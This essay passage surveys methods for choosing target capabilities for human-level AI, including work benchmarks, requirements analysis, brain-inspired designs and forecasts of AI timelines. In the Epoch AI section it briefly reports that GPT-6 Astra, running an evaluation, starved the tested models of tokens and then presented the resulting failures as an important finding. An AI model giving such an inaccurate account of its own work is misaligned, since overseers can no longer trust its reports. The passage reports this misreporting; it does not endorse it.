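The most common mistake is to treat the tasks that today's models fail as permanent weaknesses of AI. Chance alone can make these failures look more consistent than they are. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks on any attempt. A designer runs the model once on each task and keeps the roughly 500 it failed. If the same model tries those tasks again, it will solve about 250 of them, so its score will rise from 0% to 50% even though the model hasn't changed. Designers can avoid this by running each task several times before choosing, but they will still need to replace the tasks as models improve.

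### Starting from paid work

Economists and companies often care more about jobs than about faculties. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. *DAYJOB* (2026) explains that GDPval's experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses the US government's classification of occupations to choose tasks across 55 fields of non-physical work. When it came out in June, agents fully completed under 1% of its hardest tasks on average.

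Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing tasks by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and will become more so. Their GDPx, the newest benchmark of this kind, was released in November and has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, cybersecurity and AI research, but not government or real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. GDPx's choice of fields makes sense for someone deciding what to use the most expensive models for, but the benchmark can't show whether AI does all cognitive work, because much of that work is in the fields it omits.

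Freelance projects offer a simpler measure of progress, because clients have already decided what the finished work is worth. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 such projects, which took professionals an average of about 25 hours per project. An agent succeeds only if its work meets the standard expected of a commissioned professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate was 2.5% when the index was released and rose to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5, in under eight months.

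The typical error is to confuse finishing a task with doing the job it came from. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of these benchmarks, including GDPval and the freelance index. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but they note that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Someone has already worked out what needs doing and collected the files, which is the difficult part of many jobs.

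In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) came closer to a real job by testing models on work from their own organisation, Epoch AI, and grading the output as they would a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. A task that meets 65% of its requirements still goes back for revision, so the score isn't the share of work that is ready to hand over. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. But Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

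### Working back from requirements and known failures

Sloman and colleagues recommend describing in detail a situation far beyond what current machines can handle, then finding easier situations that would be steps towards it, until one is only slightly too hard. They call this backward chaining. Most researchers instead work forwards by asking what they could add to the system they already have, which may not lead towards the distant goal.

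They found that most people struggle to describe distant situations in enough detail, so they devised a grid to help. One side lists kinds of things, another lists what a robot might do with them, and a third dimension represents difficulty. One of their situations is a robot feeding a baby milk from a cup, for which part of the grid might look like this:

| | The cup | The baby |
|---|---|---|
| See | Where on the rim or handle could fingers grip, and at what angle? | Is she ready to swallow? |
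| Act on | Tilt it slowly without spilling | Bring the milk to her lips |
| Think about | What would happen if it tipped further? | What will she do when she has had enough? |

This exercise uncovers requirements that a list of faculties would miss. For example, seeing a cup includes seeing how to pick it up. The right angle for finger and thumb changes smoothly around the rim, and most people can judge it even from a dark, blurred photograph. The robot must also see what others could do with an object, since it may need to help a child or keep something out of reach.

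Sloman and colleagues also specified how the robot would have to work. They argued that it couldn't learn all this by storing links between sensations and movements, because there are far too many combinations, and that it would need new ways of representing surfaces. They made the typical error of requirements analysis, which is to move from a sound description of the task to a guess about the mechanism. Twenty years later, robots learn to handle cups and towels from recordings. Their networks must represent surfaces somehow, but engineers didn't have to work out those representations first.

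Other lists start from what current systems get wrong. The 2025 forum post that used MuZero to illustrate generalisation names six problems that AI must solve to reach human level: planning with nested tasks, continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, generalisation and reliability. It treats each as a basic research problem that larger models won't solve.

Reliability is on the list because small error rates accumulate. If a job has n steps and a system gets each one right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole job right with probability pⁿ. Over a hundred steps, a system that is 90% reliable per step gets the whole job right about 0.003% of the time, compared with 37% for one that is 99% reliable and 90% for one that is 99.9% reliable. A system that can notice and correct its own mistakes will do much better, so reliability depends partly on that ability.

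A list of language models' failures quickly becomes outdated. According to the post, models had made no progress on any of the six problems. Since then, they have learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, which is progress on generalisation and on learning from little data. They have still made little progress on continual learning.

### Why a list of faculties is not a list of prerequisites

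Helen Keller would not have met Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. She would have scored nothing for visual processing and little or nothing for auditory processing, so her total could hardly have exceeded 80 points, and some tests of memory and speed also require sight or hearing. Yet she graduated from university and wrote books. General intelligence doesn't require either sense, though humans normally have both. Burnell and colleagues accept in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

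A less obvious problem is that psychologists find faculties through factor analysis, which relies on differences between people. If everyone who takes a test gets full marks, the scores can't correlate with anything, and no factor appears. Nearly every adult knows that a hidden object still exists, for example, so this knowledge won't show up as a separate ability, however much other abilities depend on it. The method is therefore likely to miss abilities that nearly everyone has, which may include the ones a machine needs most.

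Mental faculties can also divide differently in a machine than in a person. People use separate memory systems to hold a telephone number in mind and to remember last summer, but a model with a very long input can use that input for both.

To deal with the problem, Bakshi requires each candidate to be independent of the others and supported by at least two separate research traditions, as well as necessary for any general intelligence. These conditions reduced thirty candidates to twenty-three. Necessity is hard to establish this way, though, because nobody can examine all possible minds. Three less ambitious checks can be applied to existing systems.

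An ability passes the *removal* check if taking it away makes performance fall on many different tasks. With machines, this can be a simple experiment. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it couldn't keep its reasoning between moves, so that kind of memory clearly mattered there, but to pass the check it would have to matter on many other tasks too.

*Substitution.* Can something else do the same work at an acceptable cost? Developers use long inputs in place of long-term memory, for example, and web searches in place of accurate recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these substitutes "capability contortions" and regard them as workarounds that hide a weakness. That view is right if the aim is to describe a mind, but if the aim is to find out what a machine needs, a workaround that succeeds shows that the ability was optional. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that long inputs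 are expensive and fail on work that takes days or weeks. Newer models can fit months of a worker's reading into their input, so the main question now is how well they use it.

A target capability should carry over, meaning that a system that gets better at it also gets better at tasks it wasn't trained on. A rough measure of carry-over is the gain on untrained tasks divided by the gain on the target. If training on puzzles raises a model's puzzle score by 40 points and its office-work score by 2, the ratio is 0.05, and puzzles were a poor target for anyone who wanted a model that was better at office work. The gains should be compared with those of a second model given the same amount of some other training, because new models tend to improve at everything at once.

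An ability that passes all three checks deserves a lot of effort. One that fails only the substitution check may still be worth having because it takes fewer resources than the workaround.

### An example: learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment

Someone starting a new job, or a new game, has to find out what leads to what and which actions are allowed. The five methods rate this ability very differently:

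| Method | Where the ability appears | Priority it receives |
|---|---|---|
| List faculties | One point in Hendrycks and colleagues' 100; spread over several of Burnell and colleagues' faculties | Low or unclear |
| Ask what it was for | Long childhoods and flexible skills in crows and people | High for machines that will work in many places |
| Compare people with AI | The main point of ARC-AGI-3 | Very high in March 2026, lower by December |
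| Sample paid work | Mostly absent, because tasks come with instructions | Low |
| Work from requirements or failures | Noticing unexpected effects and testing guesses; "generalisation" in the forum post | High |

Hendrycks and colleagues give one point out of 100 to what they call adaptation. They test it with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each choice was right. After a while the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 scored zero. A system could score 99 overall without being able to learn a rule from feedback, although related abilities such as induction earn points elsewhere. Burnell and colleagues' framework includes several relevant kinds of learning, planning, and the flexibility to drop an old rule, but it has no single entry for what a newcomer does.

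Paid-work benchmarks give little weight to picking up patterns from examples, because their designers write clear instructions so that grading is fair. Tasks still require this ability when the instructions leave something out. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of their organisation's graphics, which followed a rule nobody had written down, and asked for a new one in the same style. The model produced a cluttered chart, while the organisation's designer made a simple one. More generally, the models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at picking up patterns from examples.

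The removal check gives indirect evidence that the ability to learn hidden rules is important. In AI GameStore, models had some of their worst results on games that required players to work out hidden rules. We can't switch off rule-learning in a model, but we can do the reverse and supply the rules. A company could give half of its AI agents a full written manual on how the office works and let the others find out from feedback. If the agents with the manual did much better, then having to learn the rules was holding the others back.

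For many rules, a written manual works as a substitute, as it did when GPT 5.4 analysed family crests after reading a short tutorial. But a manual helps only if somebody knows the rules and can write them down, and if the rules stay the same for long enough to be worth writing. Explaining a designer's sense of what looks cluttered might take longer than a new employee takes to acquire it.

Carry-over from one capability to another is the most doubtful. By July 2026, models' success rate on freelance projects had risen more than sixfold, but they still did badly at ARC-AGI-3, so models can evidently get much better at paid work while remaining poor at unfamiliar games. The reverse also seems true, since GPT-6.2 Astra mastered the games but fell short of the employee standard in Hong's tests. Neither comparison is a controlled experiment, and an all-or-nothing standard can hide real improvement.

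Learning unfamiliar rules is therefore a reasonable target, but turn-based games no longer seem the best way to pursue it. A better target would be learning a workplace's unwritten conventions from examples and corrections. People do this constantly, existing models do it poorly, and written manuals are often no substitute for it.

### Where the methods agree and where they conflict

Continual learning has the broadest support as a target capability. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, the forum post lists the problem separately, and Burnell and colleagues write that AI systems should learn and retain new skills over time. Species that are born helpless also depend on it. The paid-work benchmarks barely test it because each task normally starts afresh, but this reflects how the benchmarks are designed more than what work requires.

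The methods disagree most about whether to include physical abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement, and digital-work benchmarks leave out physical jobs. The evolutionary and requirements-based methods treat handling objects as one of the main capabilities, and the comparison of people with AI still shows large gaps there. The choice depends on what human-level AI means. Physical abilities can wait if it means doing all cognitive work, but not if it means performing all human tasks. Even for cognitive work, the evidence from blind and deafblind people makes the case for waiting less clear, since nobody has ever become intelligent without touch and movement.

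The methods can also give very different impressions of AI in the same year. In late 2025, GPT-5 scored 57% on the definition of AGI, while the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. These numbers can both be right, because a project that needs ten abilities fails if any one is missing, whereas a sum of points gives credit for the other nine. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't predict automation.

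The methods answer different questions, so they work better in sequence than as alternatives. Paid work and Sloman's situations show what a machine should be able to do. Comparing people with AI shows where AI currently fails, and the three checks help identify which missing ability is responsible. Evolution and neuroscience are most useful after that, as sources of ideas for how to supply that ability. The study of human abilities therefore has a smaller role here than in the four-premise argument, because it is used to find solutions rather than to choose the problems.

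### Whether people are the right yardstick

Machines need not resemble people, so measuring them by human abilities may seem too narrow. Burnell and colleagues think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for AI, and they point out that AI systems already have abilities people lack. For example, a language model takes in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, so they ask only that the model understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

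George and colleagues give a deeper reason for having a yardstick, based on the No Free Lunch theorem. According to this theorem, no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm learns quickly only by making assumptions that help with some problems and hurt with others, so designers must decide which problems they care about. If they want a machine that can do what people do, human tasks are the obvious choice.

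This reply justifies using human tasks as the target, but not human faculties. A machine that can do an accountant's work has reached that target whatever its working memory is like. Faculties are still useful for diagnosis, because knowing that a system fails at planning is more helpful than knowing that it lost a client.

### Whether evolutionary accounts can be tested

People can easily invent a purpose for almost any ability, and nobody can rerun the past to check. But comparing species can test some of these explanations. Santos, Mahajan and Barnes (2005) let lemurs, which don't normally use tools, pull canes to get food. Sloman and colleagues quote their finding that the lemurs solved the problem much as tool-using primates do. This suggests that an understanding of what makes a tool work is older and more general than tool use, and counts against the idea that it evolved only in animals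 that use tools in the wild.

*Portia* jumping spiders are a less settled case. Before attacking from above, a spider may look around for some time and then take a detour through places it couldn't see from where it started, losing sight of its prey on the way. It may have some kind of map of its surroundings, but Sloman and colleagues say this hasn't been proved.

Designers can also test whether a feature proposed in an evolutionary account is useful without settling how it evolved. George and colleagues would build the feature into a program and see whether the program learns from less data and generalises further. Whether separating outlines from surfaces is worth copying, for example, depends on the result of this test, not on why it evolved.

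### When a target becomes something to train for

Once a test becomes famous, developers have a reason to train for it. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a pupil to pass the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using similar new ones, since a model that has only learned the test should do worse on these. They also define each ability by a description of the task rather than by a fixed set of questions, so that evaluators can switch to newer tests. Burnell and colleagues want private questions and independent checks of the results.

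Sloman and colleagues would rather aim for a wider range of capabilities. They criticise research that raises scores on fixed benchmarks without increasing the variety of things a system can do. They want many research groups to contribute situations that a system should handle, and they point out that people who disagree about how to build a robot can still agree that clearing a table is hard and worth doing. A developer could train a system to clear one particular table without giving it the general ability, but training it for thousands of varied situations starts to resemble teaching it that ability.

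The forum post goes furthest and advises against quantifying such abilities before researchers understand them. It compares early measurement to defining happiness by how often someone smiles. This is a fair warning about any single score, but without measurements it would be hard to discover that the post's own claim about the lack of progress had become outdated.

Training a system directly on the target capabilities does no harm if the aim is for it to do every job, because a company that trains it until it can do them all has achieved that aim. But if the aim is for the system to learn as efficiently as a person, such training makes those capabilities useless as a test of how efficiently it learns.

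## AI designs drawn from human and animal learning

According to the four-premise argument, developers who have chosen a target capability should study people and other animals to learn how to reach it. AI researchers have done this on and off since the 1940s, so we can check how well it has worked. A resemblance between a program and a brain is evidence for this approach only if the designers used what was already known about the biology.

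### Which came first

*Convolutional networks*, the standard image-recognition networks of the 2010s, drew on biology. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge in one place, while others respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima alternated units of these two types in an artificial network in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten postcodes. Their design applies each small detector to every part of the image. A detector covering 5 by 5 pixels needs only 25 weights, whereas connecting every pixel of a 28-by-28 image to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 614,656. Reusing the same weights across the image was partly an engineering idea, since cells in different parts of a brain can't share a connection.

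*Experience replay*, in which a learner stores past experiences and trains on them again, is a weaker example of a design drawn from animal learning. DeepMind used it in its Atari network and called it biologically inspired in a 2015 paper, but Long-Ji Lin had introduced it in 1992 to get more use out of each experience. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells that fired together while rats explored tended to fire together again when the rats slept. There had been earlier hints of this, but Lin's method doesn't seem to have depended on them. Dupoux and colleagues add that rodents also replay recent routes during pauses, forwards or backwards and at high speed.

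With reinforcement learning, influence ran both ways. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto started from experiments on how animals learn to expect rewards and developed *temporal-difference learning*. The learner keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow from each situation, and corrects it by the error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a monkey has learned that a light means juice worth 1, and ignore γ. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons turned out to follow this pattern. The neurons fired at unexpected juice, stopped responding once the light predicted it, and fell below their normal rate when it failed to arrive. Later, AI researchers found that programs learn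 better if they predict a range of possible rewards instead of an average. This led Will Dabney and colleagues to look for the same thing in mice, and in 2020 they reported that some dopamine neurons are consistently more optimistic than others.

The *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, took little from the brain beyond the decades-old idea of an artificial neuron. Google researchers designed it in 2017 for translation. Its central operation, attention, calculates how relevant each word is to every other, and it can do this for all the words at once, which suits graphics chips. The transformer is mathematically similar to models of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, but James Whittington and colleagues pointed this out only in 2021.

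Two of these four designs therefore drew on biology, and in both cases engineers took a general principle and changed it a good deal. This gives some support to the argument's conclusion, but the design that has brought AI closest to human abilities drew on biology least.

### A program that works out the rules

A more direct test is to build a program around a theory of how people learn and see whether it learns as quickly as they do. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) did this for video games. Two of the team also co-wrote the Frostbite paper. Their program, EMPA, repeats a cycle of modelling, exploring and planning.

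To model a game, EMPA considers possible sets of rules. These cover how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what counts as winning or losing. With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets. The program scores a set of rules θ by how well it predicts the states s that followed the actions a:

P(θ | s, a) ∝ P(s | θ, a) × P(θ)

Suppose a red block moves one square to the right, twice in a row. If it always moves right, the chance of this is 1. If it moves at random, with staying put and each of the four directions equally likely, the chance is 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25. If the two rules were considered equally likely beforehand, the first should now be given a probability of 25/26, or about 96%.

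EMPA explores by bringing into contact kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch. It will carry out a long plan just to see what happens when it reaches a distant block. It plans by simulating the game under its most probable rules and searching through possible moves. It scores moves for reaching goals, for reaching subgoals such as fetching a key, and for getting closer to either. It plans further ahead when the game is stable than when it is changing fast.

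Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Each person played six games, in which every object was a plain coloured block. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed ÷ levels in game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

A player who completes all five levels in 1,000 steps gets an efficiency score of 0.005. One who completes two levels in 250,000 steps scores 0.0000032, about 1/1,560 as much. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than people's on roughly two-thirds of the 90. A standard deep reinforcement-learning program, DDQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. DDQN touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them, while people and EMPA needed only a handful of contacts. With mostly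 random moves in place of its usual exploration, EMPA failed badly at games that required a long sequence of steps before any reward.

These results show that human-like exploration and planning are useful once a learner has the right concepts, but not that EMPA is an efficient learner in Chollet's sense, because its designers gave it so much help. It received a list of objects instead of pixels, and the rules it could consider came from the same language the games were written in. It also assumed that objects of one kind behave alike, as Dubey's players did to a large extent. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that match its concepts less closely, and say that systems with less built-in structure might perform equally well.

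Five years later, language models came close. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available reasoning models twelve games of the same kind and compared them with 32 people who had played in a brain scanner. The table shows how many levels each kind of player solved, how far its time to a first win differed from people's (0 means an exact match), and how many steps it needed to win the same level again.

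| Player | Levels solved | Difference from people's first-win times | Median steps to win again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 0 | 32 |
| EMPA | 64% | 0.49 | 34 |
| Eight reasoning models | 11–65% | 0.28–0.65 | 45–88 |
| DDQN | 28% | 3.07 | 189 |

Seven of the eight models matched people's first-win times better than EMPA did, though some of them solved few levels. The models were weak at using what they had found, and smaller ones often repeated their first winning route move for move, even after describing a shorter one. The models also had help, since they received each position as text, along with general hints about such games.

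The models' internal activity predicted the players' brain activity about ten times better than the deep reinforcement-learning programs' activity did. No one had designed these models to resemble a brain, but training on human text and then on reasoning problems had evidently produced some of the likeness that EMPA's designers had built by hand.

### Systems A, B and M

In the paper that sets out most of the four-premise argument, Dupoux and colleagues propose a much broader design with two systems. *System A* learns by observing. It can find abstract patterns in huge amounts of data, but it can't choose its data and has trouble telling causes from coincidences. *System B* learns by acting. It can discover new solutions and see what its actions cause, but it needs a great many attempts. Each can make up for the other's weaknesses. System A's predictions let System B plan instead of trying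 everything, and System B's actions give System A informative data.

Engineers currently decide when a model uses each kind of learning. In the proposal, a controller called *System M* does this instead. It monitors a few simple signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty and low energy, and opens or closes the connections between System A, System B and a memory of past events. It doesn't handle images or movements itself.

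Imagine a robot that meets an unfamiliar kind of tap:

1. System A expects water when the robot lifts the handle, but nothing comes out, so the prediction error is high.
2. System M responds by switching from ordinary action to exploration.
3. System B turns, pushes and pulls the handle, and System A learns from the results.
4. Once the predictions are accurate, System M ends the exploration and the robot fills the kettle.
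5. Later, while the robot is charging, System M disconnects the cameras and motors and replays the episode from memory, much as a sleeping brain seems to do.

Dupoux and colleagues want an outer loop, analogous to evolution, to design System M, which doesn't learn during the robot's life. A set of numbers φ, corresponding to a genome, specifies System M and the starting state of Systems A and B. The robot then lives and learns in a simulated world, and a fitness function scores its whole life. The outer loop changes φ to improve the score and starts another life. People would have to write only the fitness function and the simulated worlds.

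This would take an enormous amount of computation, because a whole life gives the outer loop just one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of lives, each with millions of pieces of experience, or at least 10¹² pieces in total. They suggest starting with simple worlds and gradually making them more varied and less predictable.

Researchers have built many of the parts. DeepMind's MuZero and Dreamer combine a learned world model with planning. Some programs explore where their predictions are poor, and others replay their most surprising memories most often. An earlier controller learned when to simulate the future and when to react. But nobody has joined these parts under one controller, and the outer loop has worked only on much simpler problems. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint and think that fully autonomous learning across many domains is probably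 decades away.

They also suggest ways to test such a system, such as counting the attempts it needs to learn a new video game. Within months, leading language models were learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, apparently without this architecture. These models already do some of System M's job when they decide in their reasoning to try an experiment, plan ahead or consult their notes. A better test would be something current models still can't do, such as improving at a job for months without anyone retraining them.

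### Learning without forgetting

Brain research has more clearly influenced attempts to prevent catastrophic forgetting, a major obstacle to continual learning. People largely avoid the problem, perhaps because the brain has two memory systems, as Transformer explains. The hippocampus stores new events quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly.

The simplest remedy for a network is to mix old training examples with new ones. Another is to protect the weights that matter most. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2017 with a method modelled on evidence that brains make important synapses harder to change. While the network learns a new task, training minimises

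error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the total if F is 100, but only 0.005 if F is 1. The method works for a limited number of tasks, because if every weight matters to some earlier task, the network can't change its weights much to learn a new one.

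Many companies instead use *low-rank adaptation*, which is not based on the brain. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, a typical addition is the product of two narrow grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many as the original grid. The original knowledge stays intact, but such a small addition is better suited to adjustments than to teaching large new skills.

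Google's recent designs return to the idea of fast and slow memory. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that changes its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, from November 2025, has layers that change at different speeds, an idea its designers took partly from brain waves. HOPE, a model built this way, did better than ordinary transformers on several benchmarks, but the versions tested had at most 1.3 billion weights. The benchmarks measured how well it kept old information, not whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less".

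A model that keeps learning would also be harder to check. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid once the model's weights had changed.

### Learning from less data

Results on data-efficient training give less support to imitating children. The BabyLM contest limits training data to 100 million words. The winner of the first contest, in 2023, was a modified transformer that scored higher on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried the more child-like approach of presenting simple material before difficult material, but this mostly failed. However, the natural order of infants' visual experience has helped networks that learn from video. In the 2024 contest, entries that used more computing tended to score higher, even with the same number of words.

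Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied the same trade-off in 2025. They limited the text to 200 million tokens but did not limit the computing. They estimated that they could match their usual method with about a fifth of the data by going over the text many times, strongly discouraging large weights, enlarging the models and combining several of them. None of these techniques came from psychology, but they show that learning from less data is possible and that companies can achieve it in part by using more computing.

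Investors are now funding more radical attempts. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October to develop ways of training models with less data and computing. The company has no product on sale, and one of its projects, rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, is more about computing than learning. TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI* describes the company's philosophy as inspired by the brain but not constrained by it.

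LeCun left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, a Paris company that works on world models (O'Brien, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). It raised about $1 billion in March 2026. In September, its vice-president Michael Rabbat said it was still in a "research and building phase" (*World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, TechCrunch, 2026). The best-known results for LeCun's approach, such as V-JEPA 2's control of a robot arm, come from his time at Meta. Investments of this size show that some investors expect present methods to be too wasteful, but they aren't evidence that the alternatives work.

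### Built-in structure and scale

If Sutton's bitter lesson is right, scale will overtake designs like EMPA. It has already overtaken the convolutional network, the clearest success of brain-inspired AI. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared it with a transformer that had much less built-in knowledge of images. The convolutional network did better when both were trained on 1.3 million pictures, but the transformer did better when they were trained on about 300 million. The assumption that the convolutional network took from the visual cortex had substituted for data, and it lost much of its value once there was enough data.

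Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested EMPA-like structure on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. One version of the agent only had to keep a written description of how each game worked. The most structured version also had to turn its description into a program, simplify that program regularly, and check that it reproduced everything the agent had seen so far. With GPT-5.4 at the lower of two effort settings, the written version scored 34% and the structured version 39%. With GPT-5.5 at the higher setting, they scored 73% and 75%. Changing the model and effort setting together therefore raised scores far more than adding structure did.

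The structured version still did best in every comparison, though it used roughly two to three times as many tokens as the written one. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the written version finished all 183 levels, in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. Sol was released after the games, so its training data may have included them, and Rodionov ran each version only once per game. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers must build in a world model. All the versions could write and run programs, so a capable model could write its own simulator when it needed one.

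People who favour brain-inspired design can reply that structure can be learned instead of built by hand, and that learned structure can grow with data and computing. EMPA's successors have moved in this direction. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) describes *TheoryCoder*, which uses a language model to write a game's rules as a Python program. It plans with the program, compares the predictions with what happens, and returns any mismatches to the language model for correction. It can describe games that EMPA's language can't, but people still have to supply its higher-level concepts, such as what it means to form a rule or reach an object. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes another such model, which solved all ten of its test games within ten lives each, while the median person solved nine.

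*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) goes further by having a network learn the basic operations itself instead of using ones its designers wrote. Given a scene before and after a change, the network selects one operation after another until it has turned the first scene into the second. The designers chose to favour short explanations, so training multiplies the remaining error by λᵏ for an explanation with k steps. If λ is 1.1, a three-step explanation with an error of 0.10 scores 0.133 and a five-step one with an error of 0.09 scores 0.145, so the shorter explanation gets the better (lower) score even though it fits slightly less well.

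This reply is sound, but it weakens the advice to study people. If training can find the structure, designers need to know what kind of experience produces it, and they can often learn that by experiment. The outer loop that Dupoux and colleagues propose would also make studying people less necessary, since it would find System M by search. Psychology can still suggest objectives and training conditions, as Byrnes and Marblestone do with innate rewards, and supply useful assumptions where data are scarce. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can't practise on 300 million taps, so it may still benefit from built-in assumptions that a language model no longer needs.

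## What the argument implies for forecasts of human-level AI

Someone can accept all four premises and still expect human-level AI soon, because a better way of learning might turn up next year. Take human-level AI to mean AI that can do all cognitive work. A forecast then depends on three questions. Does AI need more of people's ability to generalise than it has now? If so, will scaling supply it, in the wide sense that includes reinforcement learning? If scaling fails, how long will a new method take? The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the answers combine:

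| Path | Chance of this path | Chance of human-level AI within ten years on this path | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't need the ability | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| AI needs it and scaling supplies it | 80% × 50% = 40% | 80% | 32% |
| AI needs it and scaling fails | 80% × 50% = 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Total | 100% | | 64% |

To see which answer matters most, we can move each one from 10% to 90% and leave the others alone:

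| Answer that changes | Total when it is 10% | Total when it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs the ability | 78% | 62% |
| Scaling supplies it | 51% | 77% |
| A new method arrives in time | 52% | 84% |

The forecast depends most on how long a new method takes to arrive, and for someone certain of premises 3 and 4 it depends only on that. The wait also determines how much the argument about scaling matters. If a new method has a 70% chance of arriving in time, raising the chance that scaling works from 10% to 90% adds only 6 percentage points to the total probability. If the new method has a 10% chance, the same change adds 45 points.

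In September 2025 Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), gave about a 20% chance that language models would scale to a transformative technology or something more extreme. If that 20% replaces the table's 60% for the two paths without a new method, the total falls to 48%. So even a firm sceptic about scaling could think human-level AI within ten years about as likely as not. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* describes expecting superintelligence to be decades away after talking to some colleagues, and single-digit years away after talking to others.

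### Why a new paradigm need not take long

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, it isn't necessarily far away. He thinks the important question is how new the paradigm has to be. An approach like the one LeCun favours, which drops the transformer but keeps deep learning, would need an advance about as big as the transformer. A more radical approach might need one as big as deep learning.

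Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which things that have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. Suppose a paradigm is t years old and will last L years in total. If we are looking at it at a random moment in its life, the fraction t/L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next paradigm takes more than x years to arrive if L is greater than t + x, which means that t/L is less than t/(t + x). So

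P(wait longer than x years) = t/(t + x)

The probability that the wait exceeds t is one half, so the median wait is t. There is a 25% chance that the wait is shorter than t/3, because the probability of a longer wait is t/(t + t/3) = 0.75. The transformer dates from 2017, so t is 9 and the 25% point is three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes t 16 and the 25% point a little over five years. He remarks that people who expect language models to be enough think AGI will take about this long.

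The same formula gives a 25% chance that the wait is longer than 3t, which is 27 years for the transformer and 48 for deep learning. Alexander's argument therefore weakens the case for confidence in a long wait without supporting confidence in a short one.

The choice of reference event makes an enormous difference. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes networks with several layers, from 1967, and models that reason at length, from 2024:

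| An advance as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

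There are too few historical cases to test the law properly. In 1990, a forecaster counting from 1967 would have put the chance of waiting more than twenty years for the next landmark at 23/43, or 53%, and the wait was twenty years. That is a respectable result, but it is only one case, and Alexander chose the landmarks with hindsight.

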